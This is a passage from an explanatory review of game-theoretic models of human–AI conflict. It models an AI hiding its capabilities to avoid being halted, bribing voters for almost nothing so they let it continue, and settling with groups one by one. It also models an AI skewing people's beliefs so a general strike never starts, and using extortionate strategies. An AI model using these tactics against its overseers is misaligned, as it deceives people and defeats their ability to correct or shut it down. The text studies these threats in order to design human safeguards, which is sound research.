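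Such a limit is more credible than a promise to share resources later, because people can respond to a violation while they still have a good chance of winning. But they have to detect the violation first, and the AI would have a reason to hide it. Goldstein's proposals for better capability tests and more research into how AI systems work therefore matter for the commitment problem as well as the information problem.

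People could also preserve their ability to impose costs on the AI, as Mohseni advises. If they could set the terms in the second period of the example, and a war would then cost the AI 0.3 instead of 0.1, they could demand 0.4 of the second unit. Peace would be worth 1.4 to them, and they would no longer want to attack.

Some of Goldstein's other proposals involve larger trade-offs. He suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that humans and AIs have a clear border to respect. But an AI state with its own land and factories might grow stronger faster. Besides the contract rights he proposed with Salib, he suggests that AIs take part in democratic government, because democracies almost never fight each other. That evidence comes from states run by people and may not apply to AIs that don't suffer from war as human voters do.

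Hidden capability needs a different remedy. Mohseni advises against halting AIs on the basis of capability alone, since this gives every capable AI a reason to hide its abilities. If people could also test for alignment, an aligned AI would have less reason to hide. Better detection would help too, but in the example above, the test would have to catch more than 90 percent of hidden capability before a misaligned AI no longer benefited from hiding.

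Another option is to pay AIs for being honest. In the same example, a misaligned AI expects 5 from hiding, so a payment worth more than 5 to it would persuade it to reveal its ability and accept being halted. An aligned AI that gave people's payoff half the weight of its own would expect 0.6 × (10 + 0.5 × 10) − 1 = 8 from hiding, so it would need a larger payment to make up for the good it expected to do. Humans would gain if each payment cost them less than 3.

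Here the commitment problem is on the human side. Once an AI has revealed its ability and been halted, people save money by not paying it what they promised. An AI that expects this will keep hiding its ability. A reputation for paying would help if people expected to make the same offer to later AIs. Courts that let an AI sue for what it was owed would also help.

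## Many humans facing one AI: joint resistance, bribery and division

The model of halting treats humanity as one decision-maker. In practice, governments, companies and ordinary people would each decide whether to help stop an AI. Their conflicting wishes cause trouble even when they share an AI that serves them. A misaligned AI that couldn't defeat them all together could use those conflicts to deal with them separately.

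Most of the relevant models come from politics and economics, where a human ruler or lobbyist is the one dividing people. Only the models by Mohseni and by Salib and Goldstein are about AI. The older models can also describe a misaligned AI that people could stop if enough of them acted together, but not one that could overpower everyone at once.

### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. A ruler chooses whether to violate the rights of two groups, and each group then resists or gives in. The ruler stays in power unless both groups resist.

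Suppose an AI takes the ruler's place. When it respects both groups' rights, each group has 8 and the AI has 2. The AI can take 3 from one group or 3 from each. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. In that case, each group loses only that 1, and the AI ends up with 0. If the AI tries to exploit both groups, their payoffs are as follows, with group A's first.

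| | Group B resists | Group B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Group A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| Group A gives in | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is an assurance game, and each group should resist if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. But the AI can do better by exploiting only group A.

| | Group B resists | Group B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Group A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| Group A gives in | 5, 7 | 5, 8 |

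Giving in is now B's dominant strategy, because B has lost nothing and would lose 1 by helping A resist. A expects no help, so it gives in too, and the AI's payoff rises from 2 to 5. The AI could also give B one of the 3 units it took, so that B benefits from A's exploitation. Weingast argues that groups find such asymmetries hard to overcome on their own.

B has a reason to help if it may need A's help later. Suppose the two groups agree on a limit, for instance that the AI may not take anyone's land or power stations without consent, and both promise to resist any violation. If B stays out when the AI exploits A, the agreement collapses and the AI takes 3 from each group in every later period. Helping gives B 7 now and 8 in each later period, while staying out gives it 8 now and 5 later. With a discount factor of δ, helping is at least as good when

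7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 5δ/(1 − δ),

so when δ ≥ 0.25. An AI that expects both groups to resist does better by respecting the limit. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing, because the ruler's own interests lead it to comply. One of his cases is England's Glorious Revolution in the seventeenth century.

A large enough bribe could still break the agreement. At δ = 0.9, abandoning A would save B 1 today but lose it 27 in the future as the agreement collapsed, so B would do it for a payment of more than 26. Taking 3 from A in every period is worth 30 to an equally patient AI. The AI could therefore fund the bribe with what it took from A, but only if it could pay B in advance. A promise to pay gradually would be worth little, because the AI would have no reason to keep paying once the groups had stopped defending each other.

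The groups' agreement also depends on how much B loses by resisting. At the same discount factor, B would help A only if it lost no more than 27 by doing so. A more powerful AI could raise the loss above 27, and the agreement would then no longer deter the AI.

### Law as a focal point

The agreed limit works as a focal point for the two groups, and law can supply such limits. Salib and Goldstein argue in the "Is Law Irrelevant?" section of their article that law could play a similar role between humans and AIs. Granting AIs contract rights, they say, could help both sides settle on peace even if it changed nobody's payoffs, because it would show AIs how much humans gain from trade.

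Salib and Goldstein argue that law can affect how humans treat AIs, because AI companies, judges and police officers all act under domestic law. A judge who saw the strategic case for AI rights would still be unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the statute treated the AI as property. Sceptics might object that law only reflects what powerful parties already want, as realists in international relations say of international law, but no world government enforces international law.

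Salib and Goldstein also consider the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's work on neighbours who settle disputes through informal norms. If norms are enough, AI rights might emerge without legislation. But Ellickson's neighbours live in small communities and deal with each other repeatedly, whereas Salib and Goldstein expect the AI economy to be vast and impersonal.

Their proposal still depends on cooperation among humans. Rights reassure an AI only if humans honour them, and a single company or government might gain by breaking them. Other humans would then have to punish the violation and accept some loss themselves, as B does when it defends A. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) criticises social scientists who equate law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. The criticism is stronger for an AI that no government could restrain alone, because the law would then depend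 on people's willingness to defend it together.

### Buying a vote for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee's majority vote at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Dal Bó has legislatures, courts and central banks in mind, but an AI could make the same offers.

Suppose three groups vote by majority on halting an AI, and halting is worth 10 to each. The AI promises 11 to any group whose vote to continue is decisive and 0.01 to any other group that votes to continue.

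| How the other two groups vote | Payoff from voting to halt | Payoff from voting to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Both to halt | 10 | 10.01 |
| One to halt, one to continue | 10 | 11 |
| Both to continue | 0 | 0.01 |

Voting to continue is the dominant strategy for each of the three groups, so they all do it. No single group could then change the outcome by switching its vote. The AI pays 0.03 in total for a decision that leaves the groups 30 worse off, and it would make the offer even if continuing were worth only 1 to it.

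Discussion doesn't help the groups, because the only Nash equilibrium is for all of them to vote to continue. If they all promised to vote to halt, each would gain 0.01 by breaking its promise. They would be safer letting one group decide, because the AI would have to pay that group more than 10, so a committee can cost less to bribe than any one of its members would alone.

The scheme requires the groups to believe the AI's promise. In the 2004 working version of *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó suggests that a long-lived briber might keep its promises to protect its reputation. An AI that expected to escape human control after the vote would have less reason to keep them. But the AI never expects to pay the large sum, so it can offset the groups' doubt by promising more. If they saw only a 10 percent chance of payment, a promise of 110 would be worth as much to them as a guaranteed 11. The groups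 would be safe only if they were nearly sure the AI would cheat them.

Dal Bó thinks cheap capture could help explain why some interest groups get so much from politicians for so little. He cites American data in which groups received political benefits averaging around 10,000 times what they spent. The ratio fits his model but doesn't confirm it, because the groups might have received many of those benefits without spending anything.

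### Raising the price

The AI's trick fails if it can't tell which votes were decisive. With secret ballots, it can only promise payments that depend on the outcome. So to be confident of winning, it has to compensate two of the three groups in full, which costs just over 20. The cost is the same if votes are public but the AI can't make its bribes depend on how others vote.

Secrecy also prevents citizens from punishing representatives who vote against their interests. Suppose the votes are public and a representative loses φ by voting to continue, perhaps through a lower chance of re-election. The AI can compensate two representatives for everything they lose, or compensate all three for φ and promise the extra 10 only for decisive votes. Dal Bó shows that the cheaper option costs about

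min{2(10 + φ), 3φ}.

At φ = 4 this is 12, so secrecy protects the groups better, but at φ = 9 it is 27, so publicity protects them better. They work equally well when φ is about 6.7, assuming secrecy removes the penalty entirely. By this reasoning, general elections should be secret, but legislatures may do better to publish their votes. A superintelligence might infer how people voted from other evidence, which would weaken the case for secrecy.

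The groups could also create their own penalty. If each put down a deposit of 10 that it would lose by voting to continue, the AI would have to pay about 30. The groups would need to agree to a binding contract before the AI makes its offers, and someone would have to enforce it.

A unanimity rule can be just as effective, depending on which decision requires unanimity. If the AI needs the consent of all three groups to continue, every vote to continue is decisive and the AI has to pay just over 30. If halting requires all three, a single vote to continue is enough. The AI can promise each group 11 if it alone votes to continue and 0.01 if others do too, and it again wins by paying a total of 0.03. An operating licence that expired unless every group renewed it would therefore protect people much better than a right to shut the AI down by unanimous vote.

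Dal Bó considers a committee that can switch to unanimity after it hears the offers. If the switch needs every group's agreement, the AI can block it by compensating one group with about 10. If any one group can demand the switch, the AI has to satisfy every group.

Vetoes have a similar purpose in new democracies. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast argue in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that vetoes help make each group better off keeping the constitutional bargain than breaking it. But if each group could veto an AI, any one of them could block an AI that would benefit everyone, or demand a large payment for consenting.

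### Settling with one group at a time

Dal Bó's result is a special case of a problem that the economist Ilya Segal analysed in 1999. A contract has an externality if it affects people who did not sign it. Someone who deals with several people can exploit these effects by making one person's payoff depend on what the others do, a method economists call divide and rule.

An AI could also divide people with offers that don't depend on what anyone else does. Suppose three groups can resist the AI. Resistance is worth 10 to each group if all three take part, 4 to each of the remaining two if one drops out, and 0 to a group that resists alone. A group that settles gets only what the AI pays it. The AI publicly offers 10.01 to the first group, 4.01 to the second and 0.01 to the third.

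The first group does better by settling, whatever the others do. The second can foresee this, so it expects at most 4 from resisting and settles as well. The third would be left to resist alone, so it accepts 0.01. The AI pays 14.03 in total to end resistance that was worth 30 to the groups. Unlike the voting scheme, this one requires the AI to spend money, but it can pay in advance, so the groups don't need to trust it.

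The three groups are identical, yet one receives a thousand times as much as another. Each would therefore want to settle early, even though all three would be better off if nobody settled. A rule that the AI must offer everyone the same terms would remove the advantage of settling early. The AI would then have to offer each group more than 10 to be sure that all three would settle.

### When people doubt one another

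Ordinary people might fail to act together even if the AI offered them nothing. Economists study such failures with global games, in which each player has slightly different information about the same situation. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used one to model currency attacks, and later work, including Chris Edmond's, applied the method to the overthrow of governments.

Suppose people can stop an AI if at least a fraction s of them join a general strike. Each striker gives up 4 regardless of the outcome and gains 10 if the strike succeeds. People who stay home get 0. If everyone knows that s is 0.5, and knows that everyone else knows it, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone strikes and gets 6 and one in which nobody strikes and everyone gets 0.

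Now suppose each person has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of s. Someone whose estimate leaves her undecided can't tell whether most people are more or less hopeful than she is, so any turnout from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely to her. The chance that turnout reaches s is then 1 − s, and striking is worth 10(1 − s) − 4. This is positive only if s is below 0.6. When the errors are tiny, almost everyone strikes if s is 0.59 and almost nobody does if it is 0.61.

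| Cost of taking part | Largest share needed at which people still act |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80 percent |
| 4 | 60 percent |
| 6 | 40 percent |
| 8 | 20 percent |

At s = 0.61, people know that the strike would succeed if everyone joined and that each would gain 6. It fails because they aren't confident enough about what others believe. *Missing Discussions* (2024) uses a similar result, in which almost all citizens revolt if the cost is below a threshold and almost none do if it is above.

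An AI could exploit this without becoming any harder to stop. If it made everyone's estimate of s 0.05 too high and nobody suspected it, a strike that needed 57 percent would seem to need 62 percent and would never begin. People who suspected manipulation would correct for it, but might not know by how much.

In Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), citizens know that the regime may be making itself look stronger than it is, but manipulation can still help it survive, especially when each source of information is very precise. Having more sources makes the regime easier to overthrow, unless controlling many sources takes the regime little more effort than controlling a few. That exception might apply to a superintelligence that could write a million false reports almost as easily as one.

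The strike example also assumes that people gain only if they take part. If those who stayed at home also benefited, self-interested people would need a personal reason to join, such as a reward or fear of their neighbours' disapproval.

### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the bottleneck

In the bargaining model, the AI's dependence on human work gives people leverage only if they can withhold that work together. Mohseni proves that otherwise competition drives identical suppliers down to their disagreement payoffs, which are what they would get without a deal.

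Suppose three regions can each make all the chips an AI needs. Each had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would get 0.2, its disagreement payoff, if it made no deal. Each region names the payoff it wants, and the AI deals with the region that asks for the least. If one region asks for 0.6, another can win the contract by asking for 0.5, which is still more than 0.2. The undercutting continues until the winning request falls to 0.2, however badly the AI needs the chips. If the regions' disagreement payoffs were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the winner would get at most 0.2.

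The regions could avoid this by selling only as a coalition. But each member would gain by secretly undercutting the others, and the AI would benefit from encouraging this. The proof also depends on the assumption that one region can supply everything. If the AI needed chips from all three, each region could stop production by itself, and competition would no longer push a region's payoff down to 0.2.

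Mohseni accepts that controlling chips and data centres, as some AI governance proposals recommend, preserves leverage over the AI, but points out that the leverage belongs to whoever has the control. In a computed example, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, this elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI can produce 92 percent as much without human help as with it. To stay above their own baseline, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when that figure is 50 percent, and 0.96 when it is 90 percent.

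Most of that gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and loses more in a conflict. When he gave the majority the same bargaining power and conflict losses as the elite, the majority needed no alignment at the 50 percent level. The assumption is reasonable if the AI can easily replace one ordinary supplier with another. He adds that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. People outside the elite would then depend on how the elite treated them, as well as on the AI.

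### Are AIs harder to divide than people?

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce without oversight, because copies could soon outnumber humans. If the copies coordinated easily, contract and property rights might no longer give them enough reason to keep the peace. A court that can make one AI pay its debts probably couldn't do the same if a million copies all stopped paying on the same day.

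Copies that shared a goal would also be harder to bribe. Suppose humans want three copies of one AI to vote for a restriction on themselves. Defeating it is worth 30 to the copies in total, and each cares only about their combined payoff. Humans promise 11 for each decisive vote in favour and 0.01 for any other vote in favour. If two copies voted in favour, the restriction would pass and they would collect 22, but the copies would lose 30 in total, so they vote it down. The same offer worked on the three human groups because each counted only its own payments and losses.

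The copies' advantage comes from their shared goal rather than their intelligence. Three AIs that each cared only about their own payoff would accept the offer for 0.03, as the human groups did. Human groups could gain much of the copies' protection by agreeing to split any payment from the AI equally. If two groups then voted to continue for an offer of 11, each of the three would receive only about 7.3 (22/3), less than the 10 each would get from halting. The AI would have to promise more than 15 for each decisive vote and pay two groups, or just over 30 in total. The agreement would hold only if the groups could detect secret payments, since a group that hid its payment could keep all of it.

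## An AI that can predict people and commit first

To bribe or divide people, an AI has to know how they will respond to its offers. It may also be able to commit to a plan before they act. Prediction and commitment are separate advantages, and people sometimes benefit from being predictable. The models below mostly concern an AI that has its own goals but still gains from people's cooperation. They don't cover one that can take what it wants.

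### Moving first in a game of chicken

Suppose humans and an AI both want the output of a new power station, and each can either insist on having it or yield. Payoffs are listed with the humans' first.

| | AI yields | AI insists |
|---|---|---|
| Humans yield | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Humans insist | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken. It has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and in each, one side insists and the other yields. The AI can get the equilibrium it prefers by committing first, for instance by handing the decision to a simple program that it can't override and letting people inspect the program. People then get 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so they yield. If people could commit first, they would get the 5. If both sides commit to insisting before either learns of the other's commitment, both get 0.

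Prediction without commitment works in people's favour here. If the AI foresees that people will insist, it does best to yield, so people who know it can foresee their choice should insist. To prevent this, the AI has to commit to insisting no matter what it foresees, and people have to learn of the commitment before they decide.

Being predictable also helps people when the AI has to decide whether to trust them. Suppose the AI can give someone a valuable design now in return for a later payment. If she pays, both get 3. If she cheats, she gets 5 and the AI gets 0. If the AI refuses, both get 1. An AI that knows only her payoffs expects her to cheat, so it refuses.

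Now suppose the AI predicts whether she would pay, with accuracy r, and makes the deal only if it expects payment. Someone who would pay gets 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r on average, and someone who would cheat gets 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r. Being honest is better when r is above two thirds. At r = 0.9, honest people get 2.8 and cheats get 1.4. But this works only if people's characters are settled before the AI makes its prediction, because anyone who already has the design still gains by cheating.

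### Can a superhuman AI win every game?

Chess programs are superhuman in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Most dealings between people and AI are not zero-sum, and it is less obvious what "superhuman" would mean in them. In *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, Ismail (2022; journal version 2024) proposes a definition and argues that no AI could meet it against a human with certain advantages.

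The model has one human and one AI, who play each game in both roles. One player outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher over the two games. Ismail makes four assumptions:

- Strategic Unpredictability: the AI cannot perfectly predict the human's strategy.
- Access to Machine's Strategy: the human knows the AI's strategy, much as a chess player might consult a chess program during a game.
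- Rationality: the human chooses the strategy that gives her the highest payoff against the AI's strategy.
- Superhuman Machine: the AI outperforms the human in at least one game and the human never outperforms the AI. In every game, there is also some human strategy against which the AI would earn at least what people earn on average.

Ismail proves that these four assumptions contradict one another. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as they continue, but each would rather be the one who stops. A six-move version looks like this.

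| Move | Who decides | First player's payoff if the game stops here | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Second player | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | First player | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Second player | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | First player | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Second player | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | | 8 | 7 |

On move 6, the second player gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so she would stop. Expecting this, the first player would stop on move 5, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Two players who each respond perfectly to the other therefore end the game on the first move, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

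People seldom play this way. Ismail cites a review of experiments in which people got, on average, at least 40 percent of the way through games of this type. In a long game, an AI that nearly always stopped on the first move would earn less than people do, so it wouldn't count as superhuman. A superhuman AI therefore has to continue fairly often. But the human knows when the AI plans to stop and can stop one move earlier. If the AI is the second player and plans to stop on move 6, she stops on move 5 and gets 6 to its 5. If the AI moves first and never stops, she stops on move 6 and gets 8 to its 5. In both cases she outperforms the AI, which contradicts the assumption that it is superhuman.

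Ismail also shows that any three of the assumptions are consistent. Without access, the human has to guess the AI's strategy and may guess wrong. Without rationality, she may know the strategy and still respond badly. If the AI can predict her, it can respond to her choice as she responds to its, and it might outperform her in every game. Without the last assumption, the AI is not superhuman.

Ismail concludes that governments should control AI systems' access to the human data that would make people predictable, and that selected researchers should have access to research on superhuman AI. The first version of the paper, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), recommended making such research widely or even publicly accessible.

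The proof has a small error that is easy to fix. It gives people's average payoff in a game of m moves as more than 0.8m − 0.5, but with these payoffs, stopping 40 percent of the way through yields only about 0.4m + 0.5. With this correction, the argument works only for games of at least 12 moves, instead of 6.

A more serious problem arises if the AI decides at random when to stop. Suppose that as second player in the six-move game, it stops on move 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise waits until move 6. The human's best response is to plan to stop on move 5. She then gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.0 on average, and the AI gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. As first player, the AI stops on move 3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never stops. The human's best response is to wait until move 6, which gives her 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0 on average and the AI 4.4 again. Over the two games, the AI gets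 8.8 on average and a rational human who knows its strategy gets 8.0.

She could still finish ahead by stopping at her first chance in both games, for a total of 6 to the AI's 2. Ismail's formal definition of outperforming requires only that such a strategy exists, so the theorem holds under it. But a rational human wouldn't use this strategy, because it lowers her payoff from 8 to 6. Knowing the AI's strategy therefore doesn't guarantee that people who care about their own payoff will do as well as the AI. It can put them in the position of the second mover in chicken, who has to respond to a commitment already made.

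### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An AI could use the same advantage in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced extortionate strategies, which let one player claim an unfair share of the gains from cooperation, whatever the other does. For example, such a strategy can keep the AI's surplus at three times the human's, where a player's surplus is its average payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

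The AI starts by defecting, then cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both sides did in the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance that the AI cooperates next | Change in the AI's cooperation | AI's surplus minus 3 × human's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the AI cooperated | 0 | −1 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the human cooperated | 7/13 | 7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
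| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column shows the change from the AI's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) to its probability of cooperating next. Over many rounds, these changes must average zero, because the AI's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column is 13 times the third in every row, so it also averages zero. In the long run, the AI's surplus is therefore exactly three times the human's, however she plays.

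She can still choose how large both surpluses are. If she always cooperates, the AI cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. She then gets 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, per round, and the AI gets (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or about 3.73. If she always defects, both get 1. Her best response is to always cooperate, even though the AI exploits her and she would get 3 from a partner that also always cooperated.

The AI could choose a different factor. A larger factor gives the AI more if people submit, but leaves people with less to lose by refusing.

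| AI's surplus as a multiple of the human's | Human's payoff from full cooperation | AI's payoff | Human's loss from refusing | AI's loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 4.13 | 0.31 | 3.13 |

A player who adopts whatever gives it the highest payoff will give in. Press and Dyson note that only a player with a theory of mind, an understanding of how the opponent thinks, can do better. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. A human who understands this may refuse until the AI makes a fairer offer. Refusing can work only if the AI has not bound itself to its strategy and will change it when it no longer benefits the AI.

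Extortion also works badly between extortioners. Two AIs that both used the strategy above would start by defecting and never stop, so each would get a payoff of 1 per round.

### Do people give in?

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 students in Germany. Each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous. The generous programs also rewarded cooperation, but they let the human earn more than the program whenever the two sides earned less than they would have from full cooperation. The students didn't know how long the game would last or whether they faced a person or a program.

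| Program | Program's average payoff per round (cents) | Student's average payoff per round (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Mildly extortionate | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mildly generous | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Strongly generous | 23.7 | 28.0 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs. The strongly extortionate program had an extortion factor of 3, so if a student had always cooperated, it would have earned about 37 cents per round and the student 19. But students cooperated in only 34 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 68 percent against the generous ones. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

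Hilbe and colleagues estimate that a student who cooperated 10 percent less often with the strongly extortionate program earned 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, although some may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating would earn them more.

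If people reliably refuse unfair deals, even when refusing leaves them worse off, their refusal works like a commitment. An AI that foresaw these refusals would do better to offer generous deals, because the generous programs earned more. This would hold even if people couldn't outthink the AI and didn't know its strategy, as long as their refusals were predictable.

However, people give in to extortion more when they know they are playing a machine and have time to learn. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play against the strongly extortionate or strongly generous program. They varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew that they faced a computer. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Students' cooperation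 with the extortioner rose from 56 percent in the first hundred rounds to 76 percent in the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner earned 3.13 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Extortion had no such advantage in the 60-round games or when students didn't know that they faced a computer.

This result is more relevant to a superintelligence, since people would probably know what they were dealing with and interact with it for a long time. But the program couldn't change its strategy, so refusing couldn't improve its offer. People might hold out longer against an AI that could make concessions, especially if more than a few cents were at stake.

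Extortion also pays better for a player who doesn't depend on any one partner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes an experiment in which some players could replace their partners. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. Those who had the power but didn't use it to extort earned 22.1. An AI that could choose among billions of people would have the same power on a much larger scale.

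Refusal is a weaker deterrent if the AI values being ahead for its own sake. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment with a €10 bonus for outcompeting one's partner. Extortionate players earned less in the game itself than generous players did without a bonus, but the bonus more than made up the difference. Their partners' refusals didn't make them more cooperative. An AI that wanted power over people might likewise accept smaller gains to keep its lead.

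Without such a bonus, people's own attempts at extortion often fail. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in the others.

### Players who can read each other's code

Commitment can be used to cooperate as well as to make demands. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore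 a Nash equilibrium, even though neither player can punish the other later.

This program is fragile, because two versions whose code differed by one space would both defect. Each program could instead run the other to predict what it will do, but the first would then simulate the second simulating the first, without end. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a solution that Critch published in 2019. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

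Both programs can cooperate without either having to go first, even if their code differs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, since both would cooperate if they found a proof of it. They therefore find the proof if they search long enough, and they cooperate.

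People have no source code to offer, and even someone who let an AI scan her brain would have to prove that the scan was accurate and that she wouldn't change her mind afterwards. Such a proof is impossible if, as Ismail assumes, a person can always depart from what the AI predicts.

AIs that can verify one another might therefore prefer to deal among themselves. Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 3 from a deal with another AI whose cooperation it can prove. A deal with a person brings 3 if she keeps her word and 0 if she doesn't. If she is 95 percent reliable, the deal is worth 2.85 on average, so the AI chooses the other AI. To compete, she would have to offer about 5 percent more, and at 60 percent reliability she would have to offer 5 instead of 3.

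Critch and Krueger worry that an economy of highly cooperative machines could exclude people in this way, because it is hard to prove mathematically that people are trustworthy. The machines might reach an equilibrium that excludes any agent resembling a human. A human-compatible equilibrium is roughly one that people can take part in as they are. Critch and Krueger suggest developing programs that can cooperate with people as well as with one another, without getting caught in endless simulation. Early experiments would use models of human decision-making from cognitive science in place of people. Later, AI systems might use such models to judge how cooperative the people around them are. Critch and Krueger warn that the same research could help AI systems cooperate stably with one another but badly with people.

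Their proposal conflicts with Ismail's advice to keep AI systems from learning to predict people. Which advice is better depends on what the AI would do with its predictions. In the design's example, an accurate model lets honest people get deals they would otherwise be refused. An extortionate AI could use the same model to find the worst terms a person would accept. If it predicted that she would settle for 1.31 per round, it could safely demand a surplus ten times hers, but if it predicted that she would refuse anything below 2, it could demand no more than about 2.7 times hers.

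People could avoid part of this risk by making their promises verifiable without exposing how they think. In the same example, the buyer gains 2 more by cheating than by paying. If she put down a deposit worth more than 2, and a short program gave it to the AI if she didn't pay, she would do better to pay. The AI would only have to read that program to verify her promise.

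## Mixed populations of humans and AI agents

In the models so far, each side works out its best strategy by thinking about the other. People and AI agents may also copy whatever strategy seems to work. Evolutionary game theory studies this process. Biologists developed it to explain fights between animals, and its central assumption is that strategies which earn more than average become more common. A strategy can spread because its users have more offspring, because other people imitate it, or because a developer makes more copies of an AI that does well.

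If a fraction y of a population uses a strategy, the standard equation, called the replicator dynamic, makes y grow at the rate

y × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff).

In the game of chicken from the previous section, a player who insists earns 5 against someone who yields and 0 against someone who insists, while a player who yields earns 3 and 1 respectively. If players meet in random pairs and a fraction y of them insist, the average earnings are 5(1 − y) from insisting and 3(1 − y) + y, or 3 − 2y, from yielding. These are equal when y is two thirds. Insisting earns more and spreads when y is lower, and yielding does when y is higher, so the population settles where two thirds insist. Everyone then earns about 1.67 on average, although everyone would earn 3 if they all yielded.

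A strategy is evolutionarily stable, and so resists rare newcomers, if newcomers earn less against incumbents than incumbents earn against one another. It is also stable if these payoffs are equal but incumbents earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn against one another.

These models describe many AI agents living among many people, with no agent strong enough to dictate terms. We can learn little from them about a single superintelligence without rivals. But if many variants of superintelligent AI compete, selection will act on them however intelligent they are. The models also show how people's habits might change before superintelligent AI exists.

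### AI that helps everyone, or only those who help

*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) examines what kind of AI agent would spread cooperation among people who meet only once. Its AI agents follow a fixed strategy and have no goals of their own. A Samaritan AI helps everyone, including people who never help, while a discriminatory AI helps only people who help others.

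Suppose helping someone lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. Each person helps either everyone or no one. From time to time, a person looks at another member of the population, human or AI, and may copy what it does. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other member's payoff minus the person's own and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0.1, people copy someone whose payoff is 1 higher 52 percent of the time and someone whose payoff is 1 lower 48 percent of the time, so payoffs hardly matter. At β = 5, the chances are 99.3 and 0.7 percent.

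Samaritans give the same help to everyone, so people who don't help always earn 1 more than people who do. Helping can still spread, because people sometimes copy the AIs and the AIs never copy people. Let α be the AI agents' share of a large population and x the share of people who help. People drift away from helping by copying one another and towards it by copying AIs. The two flows balance when

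x = α / [(1 − α)(e^β − 1)].

Everyone helps once this reaches 1, which requires

α ≥ 1 − e^(−β).

| Strength of selection, β | Samaritan share at which all people help | People who help if Samaritans are 10 percent of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 percent | all |
| 0.5 | 39 percent | 17 percent |
| 1 | 63 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 | 99 percent | almost none |

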